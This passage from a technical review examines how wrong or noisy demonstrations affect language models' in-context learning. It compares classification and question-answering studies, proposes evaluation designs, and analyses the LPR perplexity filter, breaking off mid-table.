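Experiments on 16 classification datasets separated recognizing a task from learning it by using three kinds of prompt. The first used correct labels. The second drew labels at random from the task's own list, so the model could only recognize the task. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and removed the wording that identified the task, so the model had to learn from the prompt which inputs went with which symbol.

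Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols as labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations, and with 16 demonstrations the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with correct labels. Apparently, small models recognise tasks but learn little from the input-label pairs, while large models also learn from the pairs. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context performance was worse where the competition was stronger.

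The boundary between recognition and learning is less clear than the definitions suggest. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching the demonstrations to a pattern from its training data, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

This distinction underlies Gao's suggestion that plausible wrong answers do less harm because they still help the model recognise the task. For example, the model can tell from "tissues" that the task calls for a short biological term, but it can't tell that from a shell command. However, the suggestion doesn't explain why plausible wrong answers do any harm.

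The equation suggests a test in which the answers in a prompt with four correct demonstrations are rearranged so that none stays with its own question (9 of the 24 possible orders do this). The words to copy and the formats to imitate stay the same, so if the score drops, the model must be using the pairing of questions with answers. The four answers should be of the same type, because otherwise a date may end up below a "who" question. The test suits open-domain questions better than reading comprehension, where rearranging the answers also separates them from their passages.

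### What the classification studies found

Min and colleagues tested 12 models on 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple choice even when every label was wrong, but it lost nearly 10 points on classification. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with unrelated sentences often hurt scores more than random labels did, with losses of 3 to 16 points in several models.

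They expected open-ended generation to behave similarly but didn't test it. They explained that a fair test needs outputs that don't match their inputs but still come from the right distribution of outputs. Irrelevant noise fails this condition because it includes answers like "Crude Oil" to a "when" question. The large losses it causes therefore don't contradict their expectation. Relevant noise comes closer to meeting the condition, and it lowers the score on all four question-answering datasets.

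The small averages also hid a great deal of variation. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, fitted a straight line to each dataset's results,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

where y is accuracy and s the percentage of correct labels. They call the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. Over 17 datasets it averaged 0.309, so each percentage point of wrong labels cost about a third of a point of accuracy. It ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels.

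On most datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, the model barely beat guessing. A model that doesn't benefit from correct labels has no benefit to lose when the labels are wrong. Min and colleagues noted that several of their models, including GPT-J under the usual scoring method, were no better than guessing on many classification datasets, which may explain some of the robustness they found.

Fitting the same line to Gao's scores for random selection with four demonstrations puts question answering on the same scale:

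| Dataset | Sensitivity, irrelevant noise | Sensitivity, relevant noise |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| WebQuestions | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| SQuAD | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| SciQ | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The average classification dataset was therefore about as sensitive to wrong labels as SciQ is to plausible wrong answers, and more sensitive than the other three. The models, scores and number of demonstrations differ, and Natural Questions can't have a steep slope when its clean score is only 14.5. Even so, the contrast between fragile generation and robust classification looks much weaker than in the original comparison with Min's averages.

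Yoo and colleagues also propose a ratio that takes the zero-shot score into account. It divides the loss caused by random labels by the whole benefit of correct demonstrations:

$$\frac{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

The same ratio can be calculated for Gao's two code datasets, which have reported zero-shot scores, by replacing the random-label score with the noisy score. At a noise ratio of 60%, irrelevant noise removes 80% of the benefit of four randomly selected demonstrations, while relevant noise removes 8%. The 8% figure is probably too low, because BLEU gives credit for form. Still, demonstrations on these datasets seem to help mostly by showing the model what form the output should take.

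Later studies tested whether models can follow labels that conflict with their training. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models can infer a new mapping from altered labels. According to Pan and colleagues, it also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens the model's reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than its ability to learn new mappings. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, by Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, also concluded that models learn from the labels, although in one experiment accuracy held until about 60% of the labels were random.

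These results are compatible. In a task with two labels, randomizing 60% of the labels makes only about 30% of them wrong, so most demonstrations still support the right mapping. A model that learns from every label would also stay accurate at that level, so steady accuracy at moderate noise doesn't prove that a model ignores the labels.

### Why a short list of labels protects a classifier

Part of the protection comes from the scoring. Min's software picked the permitted label with the highest probability, so a model could put most of its probability on other words and still score full marks. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested three models without demonstrations on a task with four animal names. The models gave the correct word at most 0.2% probability, yet it was more probable than the other names 80% to 95% of the time. In free-text question answering, the correct answer has to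 be more probable than every other string the model could write.

In classification, demonstrations with wrong labels also usually include the test item's correct label. If 16 demonstrations have random labels from a list of two, the chance that the correct label never appears is 1 in 65,536. With open questions, randomly selected demonstrations rarely contain the answer to the test question, whether their own answers are right or wrong.

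The protection weakens when the demonstrations resemble the test item. Gao and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on SST2, which contains film review sentences labelled by sentiment, and AGNews, which contains news stories labelled by topic. Noise barely lowered accuracy when they selected demonstrations at random, but lowered it considerably when they used TopK or DPP to select demonstrations similar to the test item. They show these results only in a chart.

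Copying would explain this. Similar texts usually have the same label, so a model that adopts the most common label among the test item's nearest neighbours does very well on a clean pool. Suppose the test item has four neighbours that all truly belong to its class, and the model settles ties by coin toss. With two possible labels, it is right 90% of the time when 20% of the pool's labels are wrong, and 65% of the time when 40% are wrong. The labels of randomly selected demonstrations contain little information about a particular test item, so corrupting them removes little information.

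### Labels that override meaning

Liu tested the effect of which labels appear in a prompt separately from the effect of whether they are correct. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters were given eight short demonstrations, such as descriptions of a cat or dog. When all eight had the same label and the test item needed the other one, accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt contained both labels equally often. In a version with four animals, omitting the needed label did more harm than assigning labels at random, although three quarters of random labels are wrong. Accuracy fell to 0% in all three models tested when the needed label was missing, but was between 45% and 73% with random labels.

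Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense words. When every demonstration had the label "foo", the models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. This measures copying directly, though for one-word labels rather than free-text answers. When the labels varied among five nonsense words, the models gave those five a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and the correct word less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the demonstrated labels as the only permitted answers.

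That conclusion may go too far. The correct word had a similarly low probability in the four-animal task without demonstrations, so the nonsense labels may merely have failed to raise it. The result for a single real label is stronger because the correct word loses a direct comparison that it usually wins.

In another of Liu's experiments, the demonstrations used labels such as "very positive" and "very negative". The probability that the model began its answer with "very" rose from under 0.1% to between 74% and 98%, whichever sentiment the labels expressed, and the next word depended on that sentiment. The model can evidently adopt the form of an answer separately from its content, and it might do the same when question-answering demonstrations contain irrelevant noise.

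Liu's results also show that a model can work out the correct answer and then override it in later layers. The logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate layers into word predictions, was applied to Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Even when all the demonstrations had the other label, layers 9 to 11 favoured the correct one almost 100% of the time, but by layer 14 of 16 this had dropped to 0%. If the same happens with wrong answers in question answering, better instructions or a correct final demonstration might recover much of the lost accuracy. In Liu's task, one correct demonstration just before the test item raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. But recognising a cat from its description is easy, and a small model's memory of an obscure fact may be much less secure.

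### Correct demonstrations that hurt

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs but kept every label correct. For example, they might add "I can't say" to a sentence calling a film wonderful, which changes its correct label from positive to negative. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations from SST2 and an instruction that named the task.

The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Gao and colleagues also used, scored 100.0% on ordinary test sentences with unedited demonstrations, 95.0% with half of them edited, and 56.9% with all of them edited. With no demonstrations it scored 96.4%, which the paper's main text wrongly gives as the score with clean demonstrations. The zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests a test set of only 110 sentences, but a drop of 43 points is far too large to be chance. The scores of the largest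 models in the newer families hardly changed.

Replacing the inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" left the Llama 2 model's score at 85.6%, so most of the damage came from the content of the edited sentences, not from losing useful examples. On test sentences edited in the same way, the edited demonstrations raised its score from 48.0% to 88.7%. The model had apparently learned that "wonderful" goes with "negative", a rule that fits the edited sentences but fails on ordinary ones. This doesn't explain every result, because a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model fell from 39.2% to 15.8% on the edited test sentences.

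The design separates the effect of a misleading rule from the effect of false answers. It also shows that a pool with no false answers can still do harm. In question answering, a demonstration with a true answer could mislead if its question is worded like the test question but asks for something else, and TopK selection favors such similarly worded questions.

### Sorting the wrong outputs

To find out which failures occur in question answering, an experimenter can run each test question with clean and noisy versions of the same prompt and sort the outputs. They should first set aside outputs that exact match rejects but a grader accepts, since these are correct answers worded differently. The remaining wrong outputs go into four categories. The examples are answers to the test question about the smallest structural and functional units of living organisms, given after a demonstration with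 the answer "tissues".

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The output is blank, a refusal or text without an answer | I don't know |
| Copied | After normalisation, the output matches the answer of a demonstration in the prompt | tissues |
| Wrong type | The output is not the kind of thing the question asks for | 1980s |
| Plausible but false | The output is the right kind of thing but incorrect | atoms |

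Some outputs fit two categories. If a demonstration gives the answer "Earth" and the model then outputs "Earth" for the test question, the output is copied and arguably also the wrong type. It helps to record every category that applies, then count the output in the totals only under whichever comes first in the table. Software can detect copies. For the other categories, a person or a model can judge the question and output without seeing the demonstrations, since these might influence the decision. In reading comprehension, the experimenter should also record whether the output occurs in the test passage, because a phrase found there may not come from the demonstration.

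Clean prompts produce wrong outputs too, so each category should be measured by its increase over the clean prompt. On Natural Questions, where even a clean prompt produces wrong answers about 85% of the time, a copied answer often replaces another wrong one and leaves exact match unchanged. The outputs that went from right to wrong therefore need a separate count. There are few enough to read individually. In Gao's results, 60% relevant noise causes a net loss of about 81 correct answers per 1,000 questions.

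A match with a demonstration's answer can also be a coincidence, particularly when the answers are common terms such as "cells". To estimate the chance rate, the experimenter can write two different wrong answers of the same type for each demonstration, A and B, and put only A in the prompt. Matches with A include both copies and coincidences, while matches with B can only be coincidences. If r is the share of outputs that match A and $r_0$ the share that match B, the estimated share of copies is

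$$c=\frac{r-r_0}{1-r_0}$$

Suppose that 200 answers went from right to wrong, and that 50 of the new outputs match an A answer and 10 match a B answer. Then r = 25%, $r_0$ = 5% and c = 21%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Without the baseline, the experimenter would have reported 25%. Swapping A and B in half of the prompts helps keep the result from being biased if one set is more natural than the other.

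The clean outputs also need a check for copying, because a demonstration and the test question can share a correct answer, as in the organ example. Recalculating the drop without such questions shows how much of it they account for. Their share must be small under random selection, because even an answer that made up 1% of the pool would appear in only about 4% of prompts with four demonstrations. It could be much larger under TopK selection.

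### Telling a false rule from lost confidence

Both a false rule and lost confidence can produce plausible but false answers, so sorting can't separate them. The probability of the correct answer helps. For a model with accessible probabilities, the experimenter can calculate

$$\Delta=\log P(y^*\mid C,x)-\log P(y^*\mid \tilde{C},x)$$

where $y^*$ is the reference answer, C the clean demonstrations and $\tilde{C}$ the noisy ones. A positive value means that the noise made the correct answer less probable. This could still be an effect of format, since a model that has begun to answer in sentences gives every short answer a lower probability.

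SciQ's three wrong options solve this problem because they are usually about as short as the correct answer and of the same type. If the correct answer still scores higher than all three under the noisy prompt, the model can probably still identify it, and copying or format is the more likely cause of the wrong output. If a wrong option scores higher than the correct answer, the noise has changed how the model ranks plausible answers.

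An experimenter can test whether the model has learned a false rule from the demonstrations by building one into the errors. For example, every wrong answer in a prompt of date questions could be exactly ten years too late, while a control prompt would contain errors of varying size and direction. If the model has learned the rule, its own wrong dates should be ten years late more often after the first prompt than after the control. If it has only lost confidence, its errors should be equally scattered after both prompts.

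## Repeating the measurement on other and newer models

A model that uses demonstrations mainly to find the right format should react to wrong answers differently from one that learns rules from the demonstrations. The curves for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 may therefore not hold for other models.

### Other models from 2022 and 2023

Gao and colleagues also tested five other models, apparently with randomly selected demonstrations. Three are different sizes of OPT, a model family that Meta released in 2022. The others are the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. The table gives their average scores.

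| Model | Clean | 60% irrelevant | Retention | 60% relevant | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 13.06 | 5.95 | 46% | 10.42 | 80% |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.30 | 7.01 | 46% | 11.86 | 78% |
| OPT-6.7B | 23.46 | 7.68 | 33% | 14.95 | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.89 | 19.24 | 55% | 26.63 | 76% |
| Llama2-13B | 45.13 | 18.93 | 42% | 30.67 | 68% |

According to the paper, the averages for the last three models cover six datasets, so they mix exact match on question answering with BLEU on code. But the paper gives identical scores for OPT-6.7B in a comparison of OPT sizes that it describes as question answering only, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

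The mixture matters most for relevant noise. With 60% relevant noise, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 94% of its BLEU score on the code datasets but only 70% of its exact match score on question answering. Its retention over all six datasets would be 76%. With irrelevant noise, retention is about 40% either way, so that column is safer for comparing models.

Llama2-13B leads Mistral-7B by 10 points with clean demonstrations, but the two are level at 60% irrelevant noise. Scores with clean demonstrations therefore don't reliably predict which model will do better with noisy ones.

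### Whether larger models are sturdier

The three OPT models give the clearest test of model size because they belong to one family. The largest keeps the smallest share of its clean score with both kinds of noise and at every noise ratio. The model with 6.7 billion parameters scores 10.4 points higher than the one with 1.3 billion when the demonstrations are clean, but only 1.7 points higher at 60% irrelevant noise.

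This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from the pairing of inputs and answers, so wrong answers can lower their accuracy more.

The missing zero-shot scores make the comparison less certain. If OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B both scored 4 without demonstrations, then at 60% irrelevant noise the smaller model would keep 22% of the benefit of its demonstrations and the larger one 19%. In the Llama 2 family, nearly doubling the size raises retention under irrelevant noise only from about 40% to 42%. These results give no reason to expect that size alone protects a model.

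All of these models are old. Six studies from 2024 to 2026 include newer ones, but none puts wrong answers into demonstrations from Natural Questions, WebQuestions, SQuAD or SciQ. Their results can suggest what might change with a current model, but the measurement would still need to be repeated on one.

### Many demonstrations in a long prompt

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested three models that accept very long prompts (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. To add noise, they replaced the outputs of some demonstrations with outputs from others in the same prompt, so the replacements kept the usual format, unlike Gao's irrelevant noise.

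Performance fell little when less than 25% of the demonstrations were wrong, but fell markedly above that level. The decline was largest for translation into languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Ewe. Baek and colleagues suggest that the models know these languages less well and so rely more on the demonstrations. By the same reasoning, wrong demonstrations would do more damage on obscure factual questions than on familiar ones, though a demonstration about one obscure fact rarely helps a model answer a question about another.

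The apparent threshold at 25% doesn't prove that these models are more robust than Llama 2. If a pool has 25% wrong answers, about 26% of prompts with four demonstrations contain two or more of them. A prompt with 64 demonstrations, of which exactly 16 are wrong, always has three correct answers for every wrong one. With irrelevant noise, the scores estimated earlier from Gao's averages imply a loss of 12% if every prompt has exactly one wrong answer in four, but 20% if the number varies by chance around the same average. Long prompts don't contain the worst mixtures, so a model tested with them could look more robust even if it reacted to each mixture in the same way.

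Long prompts also make the choice of demonstrations less important. With 64 demonstrations, selecting the most similar examples was significantly better than random selection in only 5 of 54 comparisons. If this also holds for question answering, it would remove one reason to use TopK selection on an unreliable pool.

The study also offers some evidence on unplanned errors. Gemini Pro wrote synthetic examples, and the researchers discarded the half it rated lowest. On reasoning tasks, prompts with only synthetic examples scored 0.611, compared with 0.650 for prompts with only original ones. The losses on translation and classification were about 0.01. Synthetic examples can be worse than original ones even when their answers are correct, so wrong answers may explain only part of these losses.

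### Flipped and contradictory labels on MMLU

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025), in *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, put wrong labels into demonstrations from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their main subject is a method that turns demonstrations into adapters, small additions to a model's weights, so that the prompt needs to contain only the test question. They compared it with ordinary in-context learning on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 16 demonstrations:

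| Method | Clean | 2 of 16 wrong | 4 of 16 wrong | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 66.5 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| Adapters | 72.2 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 68.4 |

A wrong label here is presumably another option from the same question, so it has the right form but is incorrect. Four such labels still lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by 7.8 points. Min and colleagues found an average loss of only 1.7 points on multiple choice when every label was random. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the 7.8-point drop was about 19% of Llama 3.1's margin over guessing.

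Two other tables in the paper give the clean score as 64.2, which the main results list as the score with four demonstrations. If 64.2 were the right baseline, four wrong labels would lower the score by 5.5 points, still well above Min's average.

In the main results, going from four correct demonstrations to 16 raises accuracy by 2.3 points, while two wrong labels among the 16 lower it by 4.4. Someone with time to check only four demonstrations would therefore do better to use just those four than to add 12 unchecked ones, two of them wrong. The paper gives no zero-shot score, so it doesn't show whether 16 demonstrations with four mistakes are better than none.

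In the contradictory condition, four questions appeared twice, once with the correct label and once with a wrong one. Accuracy was about the same as with four flipped labels, so showing the correct answer elsewhere in the prompt apparently did little to offset the wrong one.

The adapters lost only 2.8 points with four wrong labels. However, Jukić and colleagues had used other MMLU questions to train the network that produces the adapters, so part of the adapters' score may not depend on the demonstrations.

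### False reasoning with correct answers

A demonstration can also mislead even when its final answer is right. The base-9 additions described earlier come from the NoRa dataset, for which Zhou and colleagues inserted either false steps or true but irrelevant statements, such as the names of the five oceans, into worked reasoning. Its 26,391 questions cover arithmetic in base 9 and base 11, translating commands into symbols, and family relations.

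With three demonstrations and a medium amount of noise, GPT-3.5's accuracy in base 9 fell from 46.4% to 30.3% with irrelevant statements and to 10.1% with false steps. In Gao's results, by contrast, irrelevant noise does more harm. But an irrelevant statement in the base 9 test, such as a remark about oceans, leaves the method and the answer intact, while Gao's irrelevant noise replaces the answer itself, as with "Crude Oil" for a "when" question, and so removes the only useful part of the demonstration.

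The January 2024 version of Gemini Pro, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, was only slightly more robust to false steps. It scored 88.0% on base 9 with clean reasoning, and its largest loss from false steps on any task was 66.8 points. That loss must have been on base 9, because its other clean scores in the comparison were below 66.8%. It therefore kept 24% of its base 9 score, compared with 22% for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters lost at most 2.2 points on any task, but it scored only 4.9% on base 9 with clean demonstrations.

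On family relations, GPT-3.5 scored 40.0% without demonstrations, 45.7% with clean demonstrations and 33.4% with demonstrations containing false steps. Clean demonstrations added only 5.7 points, so the moderate loss of 12.3 points from false steps left the score lower than with no demonstrations.

Zhou and colleagues also moved each correct answer to a different demonstration, much like the earlier rearrangement test for open-domain questions. In base 9, accuracy fell to 35.7%, compared with 10.1% with false steps. On one of the symbolic tasks, accuracy hardly changed. Mismatched answers apparently did less harm than a wrong method, at least on a task where the model had to learn the method from the prompt.

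In these results, a trial with a single noisy demonstration doesn't predict whether more would help. In base 9 with many false steps, one demonstration did better than none but five did worse. In base 11 with many irrelevant statements, one demonstration gave a smaller gain, from 5.5% to 7.7%, and five raised accuracy to 16.1%. The kind of noise differs between the two cases, so an experimenter should test the number of demonstrations they plan to use.

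### A noise effect that depended on the prompt

*The Power of Noise*, a study of systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, reported that adding random documents to a prompt could raise accuracy by up to about 35%. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Natural Questions. They reproduced the effect under the original conditions, then changed the prompt and the output limit step by step.

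Under the original prompt, the model had to answer in at most five tokens, or give a code word if no document contained the answer. The software cut off outputs at 15 tokens and didn't use the chat template, the formatting that normally goes around a user's message to a chat model. The table shows accuracy with only the document that contains the answer, and with 14 random documents added. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

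| Set-up | Llama 3 8B, answer document only | Llama 3 8B, with random documents | Change, Llama 3 8B | Change, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.6 | 67.9 | +53.3 | +0.1 |
| Chat template added | 67.5 | 35.2 | −32.4 | +13.8 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 77.7 | 80.8 | +3.0 | +14.3 |
| Length request and code word removed | 87.0 | 85.1 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

Adding the same 14 random documents appeared to raise Llama 3's score by 53 points or lower it by 32, depending on the prompt. With the original prompt and only the right document, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text instead of an answer. After Mazuryk and colleagues added the chat template, the 15-token limit cut off many answers, more often when the prompt contained random documents. Most of the apparent effect of the random documents came from these malformed outputs.

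The results with the final prompt were not conclusive for every model. Qwen2.5 still gained 2.2 points from random documents under a different wording, in which it was told to give a short answer and allowed to say it was unsure.

A test of wrong demonstrations could give misleading results in the same way if only the clean demonstrations stop a model from writing placeholders or long introductions. The effect of a higher token limit also depends on the scoring rule. Mazuryk and colleagues counted an output as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, so a higher limit could only raise the score. With exact match, it could lower the score by giving the model room to add words around the answer.

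### Adapting the test to models that reason first

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This could help them notice that a demonstration is wrong, or give them more steps in which to build on the mistake. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested such models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on 11 datasets. The prompts contained distracting text rather than wrong demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence.

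On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 85.0. Misleading text that another model had written to resemble the question lowered it to 37.4. If demonstrations affect reasoning models similarly, plausible wrong answers may do more harm than absurd ones, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found with Llama 2. An absurd answer, such as "Crude Oil" for a date question, should only slightly lower the accuracy of a model that takes the answer format from the instructions.

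Lee and colleagues report that misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 38% and a small DeepSeek model's by 81%. These losses look so large partly because they used the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. With ordinary averages of the same scores, the losses are 29% and 45%.

They also found that accuracy with distractors fell as the models used more reasoning tokens. Hard questions may cause both long reasoning and mistakes, so a new experiment should compare reasoning length on the same questions with clean and noisy demonstrations.

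For a fair comparison, the following should stay the same in every condition, including the one without demonstrations where it applies:

- The model version and numerical precision. A provider may update a model under the same name, so it is safest to alternate clean and noisy prompts instead of running one condition a month after the other.
- The instruction, the chat template and the place of the demonstrations. Some experimenters put them all in one message, while others present them as earlier turns in a conversation, which could make the model treat the wrong answers as its own.
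- The reasoning setting and the output limit, which needs to be high enough for the model to finish. Any output that still runs out of tokens needs a separate count.
- Temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. In base 9, GPT-3.5 scored 61.0% with clean demonstrations at temperature 0 and 46.4% at temperature 1, but 5.0% with many false steps at both. The measured loss was therefore 56 points or 41.
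- Access to search and other tools, which should normally be off. A model that looks up the answer no longer has to rely on its memory or the prompt.
- The rule for extracting the final answer. The software should score only that part, because a reasoning text may mention several wrong answers before rejecting them.

The demonstrations should contain only questions and answers, as in Gao's experiments. Adding worked reasoning would make the test more like NoRa. A note that some examples may be wrong is worth testing, but as a separate condition.

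These datasets have also been public for years, and a newer model may have seen their answers in training. It could then recognise a corrupted demonstration from memory, which would make it look more robust to wrong answers than it would be on a private pool. A small set of newly written questions would help check this.

### Reading a loss against the zero-shot score

Newer models often do well without demonstrations, which changes what a loss means. The numbers in this example are invented:

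| Model | Zero-shot | Clean | Noisy | Points lost | Retention | Margin over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 63% | +15 |
| Newer | 78 | 80 | 77 | 3 | 96% | −1 |

The errors remove half of the older model's benefit from demonstrations, so its user should still keep them. The newer model looks much more robust, but it loses 150% of its benefit, which puts it below its zero-shot score, and its user would do better to delete the demonstrations. The percentage of the benefit lost is unstable when clean demonstrations add almost nothing, because a small change in the zero-shot score can double it or reverse its sign.

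Even correct demonstrations can lower a model's score. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. The F1 score of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 0.907 without demonstrations to 0.635 with two. Llama 4 Scout fell from 0.877 to 0.695 with one demonstration and scored the same with eight. Gemini Flash Lite gained up to 0.04, and GPT-4o-mini up to 0.05.

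Two demonstrations can show at most two of the four topics, so the 70-billion-parameter model may have scored low because it treated the labels in the prompt as the only permitted ones, as in Liu's experiments. That doesn't explain Llama 4 Scout's result with eight demonstrations, which covered all four topics. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of demonstrations at each size, so another set might give different results. Their first parser misread many of the larger Llama model's wordier outputs, which made that model's loss look far worse than it was.

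If a model scores lower with clean demonstrations than zero-shot, calculating the share of the benefit lost makes no sense because there was no benefit. It is better to report the zero-shot, clean and wrong-answer scores, with the points lost and the margin over zero-shot as paired differences.

Detecting small losses also takes more test questions. Suppose noisy demonstrations make a model lose 20 correct answers out of 1,000 and gain 10. The drop is 1 point with a standard error of 0.55 points, so it could easily be chance. On all 3,610 evaluation questions of Natural Questions, the same rates would give a standard error of 0.29 points, small enough to detect the drop. Running the clean prompts twice shows how many answers change through random sampling alone.

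## Filtering out wrong demonstrations

Finding the wrong demonstrations by hand is slow in a pool of 20,000 question-answer pairs. Gao et al. and Liang et al. instead had a language model score the pairs, assuming that a wrong answer is less probable than a correct one. An answer's probability also depends on how common its words are and how hard the question is, and the two filters correct for this in different ways.

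### Perplexity and short answers

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. Gao and colleagues join the question, its passage if there is one, and the answer into a single sequence z of n tokens, then calculate

$$\text{Perplexity}(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(z_i\mid z_{<i})\right)$$

A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that always chose among eight equally probable tokens would have a perplexity of 8.

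Because the formula averages over every token, a short answer has little influence on the perplexity of a long text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage and its question have 150 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and that the answer has three tokens. Each token of the correct answer has a loss of 1, and each token of the wrong answer has a loss of 5. The two perplexities are

$$\exp\left(\frac{300+3}{153}\right)=7.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exp\left(\frac{300+15}{153}\right)=7.8$$

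The wrong answer is about 160,000 times less probable than the correct one, but it raises the perplexity of the whole pair by only 8%. A pair with a correct answer but a slightly more unusual passage, whose average loss is 2.1, has a perplexity of 8.0. Any fixed perplexity cutoff that removed the wrong pair would also remove this correct one.

An open-domain pair has no passage, so the answer has more effect on the pair's perplexity. If the question has 12 tokens with an average loss of 3, the same wrong answer raises the perplexity from 13.5 to 30.0. An average over all tokens hides the key ones, so *LongPPL*, a measure designed for long texts, focuses on those.

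When Gao and colleagues measured perplexity with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, wrong pairs did have higher values than correct ones, and irrelevant answers had slightly higher values than relevant ones. But the differences were small and the distributions overlapped. In their slides, Gao and colleagues explain the overlap with an informal equation:

$$\text{Perplexity}=\text{inherent perplexity}+\text{matching perplexity}$$

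Inherent perplexity reflects how familiar the model is with the question and its correct answer. Matching perplexity is the extra perplexity that a wrong answer adds. A hard mathematics question with a correct answer can therefore have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong one. Calculating the two parts separately requires knowing the correct answer.

### Ranking a pair against its neighbours

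Gao and colleagues propose Local Perplexity Ranking (LPR), a filter that compares each pair's perplexity only with that of similar pairs. It assumes that most pairs in the pool are correct and that similar pairs have similar inherent perplexity. If both assumptions hold, a pair with a higher perplexity than its neighbours probably has a wrong answer.

The filter runs after random, TopK or DPP selection has chosen the demonstrations. For each chosen pair, it finds the four nearest neighbours in the pool and ranks all five pairs by perplexity, lowest first. It divides each pair's rank by five and flags the pair if the result is at least 50%. If the chosen pair is flagged, the filter replaces it with its nearest unflagged neighbour.

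Here is an example with invented perplexities, in which the selected demonstration wrongly answers "Earth". The last two columns show the rank divided by five, counting ranks from 1 or from 0.

| Pair | Answer | Perplexity | Counting from 1 | Counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second neighbour: basic unit of life | cell (correct) | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Third neighbour: source of a cell's energy | mitochondria (correct) | 11 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
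| Nearest neighbour: what tissues form | organs (correct) | 13 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Selected pair: smallest unit of an organ | Earth (wrong) | 14 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fourth neighbour: what carries oxygen in blood | granite (wrong) | 16 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

LPR flags "Earth" whether ranks start at 0 or 1. If they start at 0, the nearest neighbour replaces the selected pair. If they start at 1, LPR also flags the nearest neighbour, so the second-nearest neighbour replaces the pair instead.

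Neither the paper nor the slides state whether ranks start at 0 or 1, which affects how many correct pairs LPR replaces, so anyone who uses it should check the released code. If all five pairs in a group are correct and selection doesn't favour high or low perplexity, the selected pair is equally likely to have any rank. LPR then replaces it 60% of the time if ranks start at 1 and 40% of the time if they start at 0. On a clean pool, it would unnecessarily replace an average of 2.4 or 1.6 of four demonstrations, respectively.

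These unnecessary replacements do little harm under random selection, because one correct pair is about as good as another. Under TopK selection, they remove some of the pairs closest to the test question and put less similar ones in their place.

### Why LPR weakens when most pairs are wrong

LPR accepts two or three pairs in every group of five, depending on where ranks start, even if only one of the five is correct. Let m be the number it accepts and W the number of wrong pairs in the group. If the experimenter corrupted pairs independently and perplexity ranked every wrong pair above every correct one, the share of wrong demonstrations after filtering would be

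$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;W-(5-m))\big]$$

The table compares this ideal case with Gao and colleagues' results for random selection and irrelevant noise. The last column gives the interpolated noise ratio at which an unfiltered pool would match the filtered pool's average score over the four question-answering datasets.

| Noise ratio in the pool | Left by perfect ranking, counting from 1 | Left by perfect ranking, counting from 0 | Noise ratio with the same score |
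|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 2% | 3% |
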